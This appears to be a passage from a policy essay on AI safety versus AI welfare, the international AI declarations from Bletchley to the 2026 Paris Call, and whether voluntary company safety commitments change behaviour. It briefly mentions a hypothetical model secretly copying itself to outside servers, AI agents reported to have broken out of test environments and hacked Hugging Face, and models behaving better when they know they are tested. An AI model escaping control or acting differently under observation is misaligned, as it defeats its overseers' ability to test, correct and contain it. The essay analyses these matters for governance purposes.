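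Suppose a company discovers that one of its models has been secretly copying itself to outside servers. The company wants to pause the model, feed it false information to see what else it would do, retrain it to stop trying to escape, and delete it if retraining fails. This is ordinary engineering if the model has no moral status, but if it does, the company is planning to confine, deceive, alter and possibly kill someone.

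In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), the philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims concluded that there is a moderately strong tension between the two. They recommended looking for measures that promote both, and working out in advance how to handle the conflicts that remain.

Pausing the model is the easiest step to defend. Sunstein notes that humans keep a right of self-defence even against a being with rights, and the police may detain a dangerous person. A pause is also reversible if the company saves the model's state. Yet safety researchers want to be able to pause systems that have done nothing wrong, because a well-hidden danger may not be noticed until it is too late. The nearest human equivalent is quarantine, which people accept for the innocent as long as it is brief and has a real reason.

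A requirement to hold a hearing before pausing an AI system would be much harder to agree on than a requirement to save the system's state. Suppose, with invented figures, that saving the state costs $1,000, and that a hearing takes a day, during which a suspect system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 billion of damage. The delay then has an expected cost of $1 million. Someone who thinks the system almost certainly feels nothing could accept saving its state but would be foolish to accept the hearing. The company could instead pause the system first and hold the hearing afterwards, which protects the public and still lets someone object before anything irreversible happens.

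Testing often depends on deception, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better. Psychologists also deceive volunteers, but they normally get consent to the study and explain the deception afterwards. A company could at least record why it needs a test and avoid making the scenario more distressing than the purpose requires. Laboratories already have to justify experiments on vertebrates in roughly this way. For someone who doubts that AI systems have moral status, this would be a small burden if companies did it for whole groups of tests, but a large one if they had to do it separately for each of many thousands.

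Retraining is the hardest case because changing an adult's values by force is among the worst things one person can do to another, but leaving a capable system with dangerous values could be a disaster. Saving a copy of the old version only partly helps, because the copy isn't running and philosophers would disagree about whether the retrained model is the same individual. The retrained model might say it is glad of the change, but the company trained it to be the kind of system that says so. Schwitzgebel raises, but doesn't try to resolve, a related puzzle about systems built as "happy slaves", who want no rights and eagerly sacrifice themselves for trivial human interests.

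Long has written more hopefully elsewhere than he did with Sebo and Sims, arguing that efforts to improve safety and welfare often support each other. For instance, better tools for reading a model's internal workings could reveal both hidden plans and hidden distress, and a model that expects decent treatment may have less reason to resist control. Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad are less hopeful. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, they argue that if people create systems with moral status, it will be extremely difficult to keep them safe without mistreating them, and that the chance to avoid creating such systems may not last. In *AI Welfare Risks* (2025), Adrià Moret treats the conflict between safety and welfare as another reason to slow AI development. People who fear catastrophe could support a slowdown without sharing his concern for AI welfare.

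Rules about research and storage seem able to avoid deciding whether AI systems have moral status, because preventing catastrophe and protecting the systems mostly require the same measures there. The case is less convincing for retraining. Schwitzgebel notes that even partial legal protection would make it harder to shut down, test, confine and modify AI systems, which are the powers that people worried about catastrophe most want to keep.

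### Rules that hold up either way

A rule survives the uncertainty if it would be defensible whether or not the systems it covers have moral status.

| Rule | If the systems have no moral status | If they do |
|---|---|---|
| Owners pay for harm their systems cause | Victims receive compensation | Still fair, as with employers |
| Companies store retired models | Cheap, and useful for research | Some mistakes remain correctable |
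| Companies may pause a dangerous system | Ordinary precaution | Defensible as self-defence |
| Companies record the reason for distressing tests | Small cost | Prevents some needless suffering |
| Companies may retrain or delete any system at will | Normal use of property | Possibly a grave wrong |
| Nobody may pause a system without its consent | Dangerous, with no benefit to anyone | Perhaps a right, except in emergencies |
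| The law declares all AI nonsentient | Unnecessary | False if they can feel, and an obstacle to protecting them |

The first four rules can be defended whether or not AI systems have moral status, but the last three can't. A ban on legal personality is harder to classify. It does no harm if the systems have no moral status and nobody needs the kind of liability that Leibo and colleagues describe. If some systems have moral status like an animal's, legislators can still protect them through other laws. But if some have moral status like a person's, the ban denies them a hearing, and an expiry date would at least make legislators reconsider the question. Contract and property rights for AI can be defended whether or not the systems have moral status, but only if one accepts Salib and Goldstein's forecast of conflict.

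The four remaining rules are also fairly cheap to follow, and they would be far too little for a being that deserved equality with humans. Storing a model may allow someone to restart it and treat it better, but it can't undo any suffering the model has already experienced. Legislators who adopt only these rules have not entirely avoided deciding whether models have moral status, because until they do more, companies will go on retraining and deleting models as though they had none.

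## What do the international AI declarations agree on, and what do they leave out?

No legislature makes law for the whole world, so governments that want common rules for AI have to persuade one another. Since 2023 they have held a series of summits, most of which ended with a declaration. The signatories included close allies and governments at war with each other, and they can't all have held the same view of how dangerous AI is.

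### Bletchley and the word "catastrophic"

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union affirmed that the most advanced AI models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The United States and China both joined, as did India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined a year later.

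A government that put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand and one that put it at one in five could both sign this declaration, because both would accept that catastrophe is possible. The governments also agreed that it was hard to say more because nobody fully understood what these models could do.

The declaration gives just as much attention to present-day harms. Before turning to the most advanced models, it discusses AI in housing, employment, health and justice, and lists fairness, privacy and bias among the problems to address. It calls all of these issues "critically important". People worried about hiring software and people worried about losing control of AI could both find their concern in the declaration without conceding that the other's mattered more.

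The governments' promises were much weaker than their description of the danger. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks from the most advanced models. Each country would write its own policies, which might differ, and together they would support a network of researchers. They encouraged companies to be open about their plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities. The only commitment with a date was to meet again in 2024.

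A smaller group discussed testing on the second day. The British chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023), lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, together with companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. China, India and Brazil had joined the declaration but are not listed.

### Seoul's two texts

In May 2024, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU agreed on the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The agenda now included innovation and inclusivity as well as safety, and the leaders called the three "inter-related goals". They referred to "the broad range of risks from AI" but no longer mentioned catastrophic harm. They supported one another's efforts to set up AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, and noted that some companies had made commitments at the summit.

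The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, without China, issued a statement about severe risks, so this doesn't show that governments had stopped worrying ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024). The ministers were concerned about models that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, or that could evade human oversight. They planned to define thresholds above which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* called these thresholds red lines, but noted that the statement lacked specifics.

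The ministers agreed only to look for a threshold, not to set one. A threshold might have given people with different views on AI the same thing to check, as the 14-day limit did for embryo research.

### Two refusals in Paris

The signatories to the declaration from France's AI Action Summit in February 2025 included China and India, which had helped to organise the summit, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The United States and Britain did not sign.

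The signatories of the Paris AI summit statement promised to "address the risks that AI could pose to the integrity of information", as quoted in Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. The statement also covers human rights, linguistic diversity and gender equality. But Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*, found nothing concrete in it about AI safety. It doesn't mention the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on advanced AI, complained that the signatories had completely ignored what governments agreed at Bletchley about smarter-than-human systems.

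Severe risk got little attention at the summit itself. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, reports that from the opening address onwards, delegates were told they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Organisations that wanted to present work on emerging security threats hurriedly booked hotels around the city to do so. There was also little discussion of harms that AI already causes, so the organisers had not simply favoured current harms over severe risks.

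ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that the British government said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back. So Britain wanted the text to do more about AI's dangers, while the United States was wary of anything that might lead to regulation. If both governments meant what they said, their refusal was itself an incompletely theorized agreement, because they reached the same decision for nearly opposite reasons.

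### What changed in New Delhi

A year later, both governments endorsed the declaration of India's AI Impact Summit. More endorsements followed after the summit, and by late April 2026 the list in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) had 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agricultural development. The countries included Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and Cuba.

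The words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration that governments endorsed, while "voluntary" appears ten times. In most sections, governments "take note of" or "recognize" some project, such as a network of scientific institutions or a charter on access to AI resources, and taking note of a charter doesn't commit a government to follow it.

The declarations' language changed considerably between Bletchley and New Delhi. At Bletchley, governments said that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

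The new text met the American objection almost completely. Governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", promised to respect national sovereignty, and wanted policies that enable innovation. The United States still opposed international control of AI. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling it, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

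Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi is harder to explain, because the reasons it gave for refusing in Paris would also have justified refusing there. It had asked for practical clarity and more on national security, but the New Delhi text contains no plan for global governance and only that one mild sentence on security. Perhaps the British government saw no harm in a text that required nothing of it, or did not want to refuse without the United States.

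### The Paris Call

Events then brought severe risk back onto the agenda. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated with one another and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this and other break-ins as the background to the UN meetings that September.

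On 21 September, leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which mentioned AI systems gaining access to real computers without permission. They asked companies to write safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing". They didn't say who would make the testing mandatory, and a company can hardly impose that requirement on itself. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could bring governments together "when capability thresholds are crossed". The United States and China did not join, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) points out.

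Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six governments, ten companies and four civil-society organisations, and invites others to join. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, making nine governments, but omitted the Japanese firm Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. The signatories wanted immediate results in incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification", which the Canadian copy lacks.

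Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the American Treasury Secretary joined the discussions but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

The signatories described severe risk in more detail than governments had at Bletchley, though they didn't use the word "catastrophic". They named misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The companies that signed committed to installing ways of shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Many of the most capable models come from American companies, so the signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft partly made up for the US government's absence.

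| Text | Who agreed | Wording on severe harm | Dated promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | To meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | None | None |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, including China but not the US or UK | None | None |
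| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries by late April 2026, including the US, UK and China | None | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 governments by 10 November, including the UK but not the US or China | Weapons, cyberattacks and "loss of control" | None |

Governments wrote less about severe risk as the list of signatories grew, and more when it shrank again, but this doesn't prove that they must choose between a long list of signatories and strong wording. China and the United States both signed the strongest wording, at Bletchley, while a small group of allies left the subject out in Seoul. Circumstances had also changed, since the United States had a new president by the Paris summit and governments had real incidents to respond to by November 2026.

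### Which clauses are rules?

Few of the main clauses are particular rules that officials could check without agreeing about the danger.

| Clause | Kind of agreement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will "as appropriate act" on risks from advanced models (Bletchley) | Abstraction | Each government decides what is appropriate |
| Governments will meet again in 2024 (Bletchley) | Particular rule | Anyone can see whether they met |
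| Governments support efforts to create safety institutes (Seoul) | Abstraction | Nobody has to found or fund one |
| AI should be open, inclusive and ethical (Paris, 2025) | Abstraction | Signatories can disagree about what this requires |
| Governments "take note of" voluntary projects (New Delhi) | Neither | Nobody accepts a duty or a principle |
| Companies will be able to shut down their models (Paris Call) | Particular rule, in part | An inspector could look for the mechanism, but nothing determines when to use it |
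| Companies will support outside evaluation "where appropriate" (Paris Call) | Abstraction | A company can decide that it isn't appropriate |
| Signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format (Paris Call) | Particular rule, in part | They still have to agree on the format and on what is sensitive |
| Governments will offer whistleblowers a confidential channel (Paris Call) | Particular rule | The channel exists or it doesn't, though there is no deadline |

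The shutdown clause is the most interesting of these because both people who expect AI to escape human control and people who only fear an expensive malfunction will want a shutdown mechanism. But a company could build the mechanism, ignore every warning and still keep its promise. A conditional commitment would also state which events require the company to use the mechanism.

Small qualifications turn the declarations' rules back into principles. The Bletchley Declaration uses "appropriate" nine times, counting one "context-appropriate". The Paris Call is worded more firmly, with signatories promising "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". But the promise covers only standards that national authorities have set or recognised, so it adds little in a country that has none.

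None of the five texts limits how dangerous a model may be. Their most definite clauses cover meetings, publication, reporting channels and equipment. People can accept these clauses however likely they think catastrophe is.

### A position on legal personality

None of the five texts mentions the moral status or legal personality of AI systems. But in the earlier and less famous Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, adopted in November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states agreed that responsibility for what AI does must always lie with people or organisations, and that "AI systems should not be given legal personality themselves". The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time.

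This is a particular rule, since anyone can check whether a country has made an AI system a legal person. It is also a good example of an incompletely theorized agreement. The sentence appears in a passage on accountability, so its reason is only that somebody has to answer for the harm. A government can accept that reason whether it is certain machines can't feel or has never thought about it. Like Tennessee's law, the Recommendation denies AI legal personality without denying that it could have moral status. UNESCO's members did consider how AI might affect people's sense of what is special about human experience, but this is a concern about humans rather than about the moral status of AI.

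The Recommendation isn't binding, so a country could adopt the proposals of Leibo and colleagues, or of Salib and Goldstein, without breaking international law. But it would have to explain why it had changed its position.

There is also a binding treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. Britain, the EU and the United States signed on the first day. Each party must assess the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium. It must also report on what it has done within two years of joining. In the five declarations, the only specific commitments with a named party and a date are for meetings.

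But a government must ratify the convention, not just sign it, to be bound by it. The convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. A year after it opened for signature, too few had done so. The convention excludes national defence and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, whose models prompt most of the fear of catastrophe. It contains no special rules on catastrophic risk or the moral status of AI.

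### Agreeing on how to study the dispute

Governments that disagree on a question about AI may still agree on who should study it. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the subject. In Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres says the Panel gives all countries the same evidence and the Dialogue gives each of them a voice.

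This is an agreement on a procedure, and a sensible one. As with Hadfield's registry, sceptics and worried people can each expect the evidence to favour them. The Panel has started with questions that evidence can answer. One of its briefs describes the July break-in at Hugging Face, and governments can agree on what those agents did even if they disagree about what future agents will do. But shared evidence may not bring their forecasts of catastrophe much closer together, as the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment showed. It would probably narrow disagreements about moral status even less.

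A procedure also works only if governments trust the people who run it. The Assembly created the Panel without a vote, but when it appointed the 40 members in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration later that month, apparently more comfortable with a text that required nothing of it than with a body that might reach conclusions. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

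### Deliberate silence and mere absence

An agreement is incompletely theorized on a question only if the parties would have answered it differently from one another, or declined to answer it, and accepted the same terms anyway. Their silence is deliberate if they knew about the disagreement and set it aside. A fishing treaty doesn't mention free will, but its parties didn't agree to leave that question open, because they never thought about it.

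The clearest evidence that negotiators knowingly left an issue out is in an agreement's text. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty describes the territorial dispute and states that the treaty doesn't affect it. The Council of Europe's convention explicitly excludes national defence, so its negotiators clearly had it in mind.

The Bletchley Declaration comes fairly close to being an agreement that leaves catastrophic risk unresolved. Governments recorded that they didn't fully understand the most advanced models, and promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the dangers. They plainly knew that the size of the risk was unsettled. *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes a "shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI", but governments agreed only that catastrophic harm was possible.

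The governments that met in Paris in 2025 almost certainly left severe risk out of their declaration deliberately. Most of the larger ones had signed the Bletchley wording 15 months earlier, and they had a new scientific report on the subject. Britain's objection shows that at least one government thought the text neglected security. The signatories dropped the subject and agreed about other things. This was not an incompletely theorized agreement on catastrophic risk, because they did not adopt any rule on it that both sceptics and worried governments could support.

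The evidence for New Delhi is thinner. Nine days before the declaration, EU officials circulated a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It is almost identical to the final text, apart from small errors and a blank for the number of countries, and it contains no sentence about risk that was later cut. An earlier draft may have had one. Diplomats who had been at Bletchley must have noticed how the two declarations differed, but the draft doesn't show that anyone asked for stronger wording and was refused.

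No delegation appears to have raised the moral status of AI systems in negotiating the five texts, so it would be wrong to present the declarations as agreements that leave moral status unresolved. If negotiators had discussed the question and included a clause reserving it, a government that later wanted to protect AI systems could cite that clause. As things stand, it could only say that nobody had ruled such protection out.

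The declarations' wording isn't neutral on moral status, either. At Bletchley, governments wanted AI to be "human-centric", and in the Call for Control leaders wrote that it "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". People could follow that principle and still treat an AI system as decently as they treat a dog. But if a future system deserved equality with humans, permanent human control over it would be very hard to defend. The leaders were thinking about safety and probably did not notice that their wording had implications for moral status.

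### Guterres's deadline

On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked UN member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. He said countries needed to share information about serious incidents and near misses so they could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He had also called for such a framework in September.

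The UN chief addressed his request to a specific party and set a deadline, which most of the declarations don't do, but it is only a request. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

Governments that disagree about the risk could still accept some of this. They could adopt common testing methods, for instance, as long as they didn't have to agree on what the results meant. But when Guterres spoke to the Security Council the next day, he also asked for the safeguards the risks require, and governments can't choose those without some view of how large the risks are.

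He also needs the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. Four days before the Barbados speech, Euronews' *Trump rejette une régulation mondiale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Trump had rejected global regulation while China's president, Xi Jinping, wanted to cooperate on safety. A framework without the United States would leave out the government with the most direct power over OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

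### Broad declarations or narrow bans?

Supporters can fairly argue that broad declarations keep rivals talking and that later negotiators can make them specific. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding, but in 1966 the General Assembly adopted two binding covenants based on it, which came into force in 1976. Governments that had accepted the declaration's principles already had a list of subjects to negotiate, and refusing to make those principles binding would have been awkward to explain.

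AI diplomats have also built on earlier texts to some extent. The Paris Call cites the company commitments from Seoul and the Call for Control as its groundwork. The United States and China, which had both joined at Bletchley and New Delhi, agreed in September 2026 to what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. The deal at least shows that the two rivals can agree on something specific, though the declarations may not have contributed to it.

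Critics think the declarations are mostly empty. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA considered the Paris Call too weak to be effective, and the signatories set no common limits on risk. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the calls for coordination but thought the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions. After the 2025 summit, a column in the Deccan Herald recalled that thousands of people died in cars before seat belts became mandatory in the 1960s.

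The wording from 2023 to early 2026 supports the critics, because it didn't become more definite, as it should have if broad declarations lead to specific ones. Governments went from "catastrophic" harm at Bletchley to a plan for thresholds in Seoul, and then to a declaration in New Delhi without the word "risk". The Paris Call reversed this, but with only a tenth as many governments as New Delhi. Human-rights negotiators took 18 years to turn their declaration into covenants, which is too slow for anyone who shares the forecast of Lifland and his colleagues, though a sceptic could wait that long.

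A vague text can also do some harm, because a government can sign it and tell voters it has acted. Stix and Maas warn of a similar problem, in which people agree on a principle but no policy follows.

Negotiators could instead start with a few narrow bans. More than 300 prominent people, including 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or Turing Awards, have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks governments to agree on things nobody may do with AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei also suggested narrow agreements to the Security Council in September 2026. He wanted agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify what AI systems can do.

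Governments that doubt AI poses a catastrophic risk would lose little by agreeing not to use it to make biological weapons. Most countries have already renounced these weapons under a 1972 convention, so they would give up nothing. Nuclear weapons are another promising subject for agreement. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them, and neither had to accept the other's view of AI to do so.

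But the 1972 convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. A ban on AI-designed weapons would be at least as hard to verify, because a laboratory could use the same model to design a weapon or a vaccine. These bans also deal with people who misuse AI, whom almost every government already opposes. They would not restrain a company building a system it may be unable to control, and that is what the sceptical and the worried governments disagree about.

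## Do such agreements change what governments and companies do?

A company can keep a promise to test its models before release even if the promise made no difference, because it would have tested them anyway. To tell whether an agreement worked, researchers have to compare what the parties did with what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so researchers can only estimate it, for instance from what the parties did before signing or what similar companies that never signed did afterwards.

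### Haydn or Mahler

In the early 1990s, several scholars of international law reported that governments keep most of their treaties, although hardly anyone punishes those that don't. They concluded that punishment matters little, and that violations mostly happen because the wording is unclear, governments lack money or staff, or circumstances change. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but thought the conclusion didn't follow.

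They imagined a school-board member who suspects that orchestra rehearsals are a waste of money. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that hasn't, and counts the mistakes. Both orchestras make very few, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her own orchestra switched from Mahler to Haydn, whose music is easier to play.

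Governments rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that they agreed to easy things. Downs and his co-authors used the term "depth of cooperation" for how far a treaty requires governments to depart from what they would have done without it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that ten AI companies each release ten models a year and would test eight without any agreement. If they all pledge to test at least eight, every company complies but none tests any extra models. If they pledge to test all ten, perhaps six companies comply and four still test eight. Compliance falls to 60 percent, but the companies test twelve more models a year.

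Deep agreements are harder to keep because countries gain more by cheating on them. Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that would charge each other tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. Each could punish the other's cheating by going back to high tariffs, and the model calculated how long the punishment would have to last to deter cheating. For a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, two rounds of punishment are enough. Longer punishments can support deeper cuts, but even a threat never to cooperate again cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

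They found that many real treaties required little. SALT II, an arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, let the two sides increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent, which was close to what they had planned. The New Delhi declaration on AI probably requires even less, since governments can comply with much of it by taking note of things.

Defenders of shallow agreements can reply that such agreements often deepen. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was shallow by this measure because most of the early cuts came before governments ratified it. But within five years, governments had agreed to phase out the main chemicals completely.

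Downs and his co-authors accepted that cooperation may begin with easy agreements, but thought it usually needs stronger enforcement to go further. The history of trade agreements supports them. Under the old world trade agreement, GATT, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to remove many more trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, which automatically authorises retaliation if the offender neither stops nor provides compensation. Still, Downs and his co-authors conceded that changes in technology, prices and ideas had done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. The ozone agreement may have become stricter partly because companies found substitutes for the chemicals it restricted.

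### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people try to make their models misbehave before release (red-teaming), to protect model weights from theft, and to reward outsiders who report flaws.

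Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions about each company. Two researchers answered every question separately, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed about 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

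| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on risks | 53% |
| Red-team models | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Secure model weights | 23% |

The highest score is misleading because half of the companies had no audio or image models, and most of those got full marks for that reason. The eight with such models averaged 84 percent. The lowest score is uncertain. The paper's summary gives it as 17 percent, and the difference depends entirely on whether Palantir gets full marks or none. Companies also have good reasons not to publish details of their security, so a low score doesn't prove that they broke the promise.

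Some of Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the commitments were often shallow, although the researchers did not try to measure what the companies would have done without them. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but such reporting also helps to advertise the models. The first seven signatories scored 69 percent on average, and the eight that joined in September scored 45 percent. The researchers suspected that the first group's existing business practices fitted the commitments better.

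Companies that signed a promise to report publicly did not reliably become more open. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all made the same promise. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) compares six companies over three years. Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025, while Anthropic rose into the top two.

### The Seoul deadline

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required each company to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Each company would set thresholds at which a risk became "intolerable", explain how it had chosen them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model whose risks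 it couldn't keep below the thresholds. Four more organisations joined later, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

Ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework by about the deadline of 10 February 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI (only a draft). IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that assessed more than whether a framework existed, concluded that most signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not kept all their commitments.

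Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the commitments made there can't explain why those companies wrote them. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in the last week or so before the commitments' deadline. They might have done so eventually anyway, but the timing is probably the best evidence that a voluntary commitment has changed what AI companies do.

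The frameworks were weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. This is a demanding standard for a young industry, but a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. No company scored above 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many companies used words like "severe" without explaining how to measure severity, and phrases like "may consider" that left them free not to act.

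Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, not what they did. Companies' actions are harder to assess, and some assessments rely on what the companies themselves report. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce catastrophic risks, asked companies how far they had implemented their frameworks. Based on such answers, its *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists xAI's framework as "substantially implemented". Eight months later, the institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

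Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short safety report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined the model.

The text of the commitments doesn't settle who was right, because the companies promised "public transparency" about how they carried them out but set no deadline for reporting on a new model and didn't say whether an experimental release counts. If they had promised to publish their test results on the day the public first got access, there would have been much less to argue about.

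### The retreat from pausing

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to early June. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had both signed the Seoul commitments, but neither had published a full safety framework sixteen months after the deadline.

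The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the grading penalises companies that release their models openly, whose customers can add their own safety controls. These are good reasons to be cautious about the grades, but they matter less for the weakened pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's framework.

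A promise to pause is about the most demanding one an AI company can make, since it could cost billions of dollars and let a competitor take the lead. The tariff model predicts that companies will abandon such a promise first when nobody can punish them for breaking it. But a company might also abandon it after sincerely concluding that pausing alone would do little good. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they would support a slowdown if other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopped on the same terms and everyone could verify it. The Future of Life Institute objects that the companies have not said what would trigger such a pause or who would judge.

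### Do companies keep specific promises more often?

If Sunstein's distinction is useful here, companies should keep particular rules more often than abstract principles, or at least outsiders should be able to detect violations of particular rules more easily. The White House scores don't neatly fit this prediction. Companies averaged only 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who find flaws, one of the more specific commitments, compared with 55 percent on researching risks to society, which includes a promise to protect children.

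But companies can easily score well on a vague promise, because almost any good deed satisfies it. Wang and her co-authors had to decide what the vague promises meant, and they gave credit generously. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child exploitation there. Companies still scored poorly on some vague promises, with only two getting credit for empowering their safety teams and none for helping citizens understand AI.

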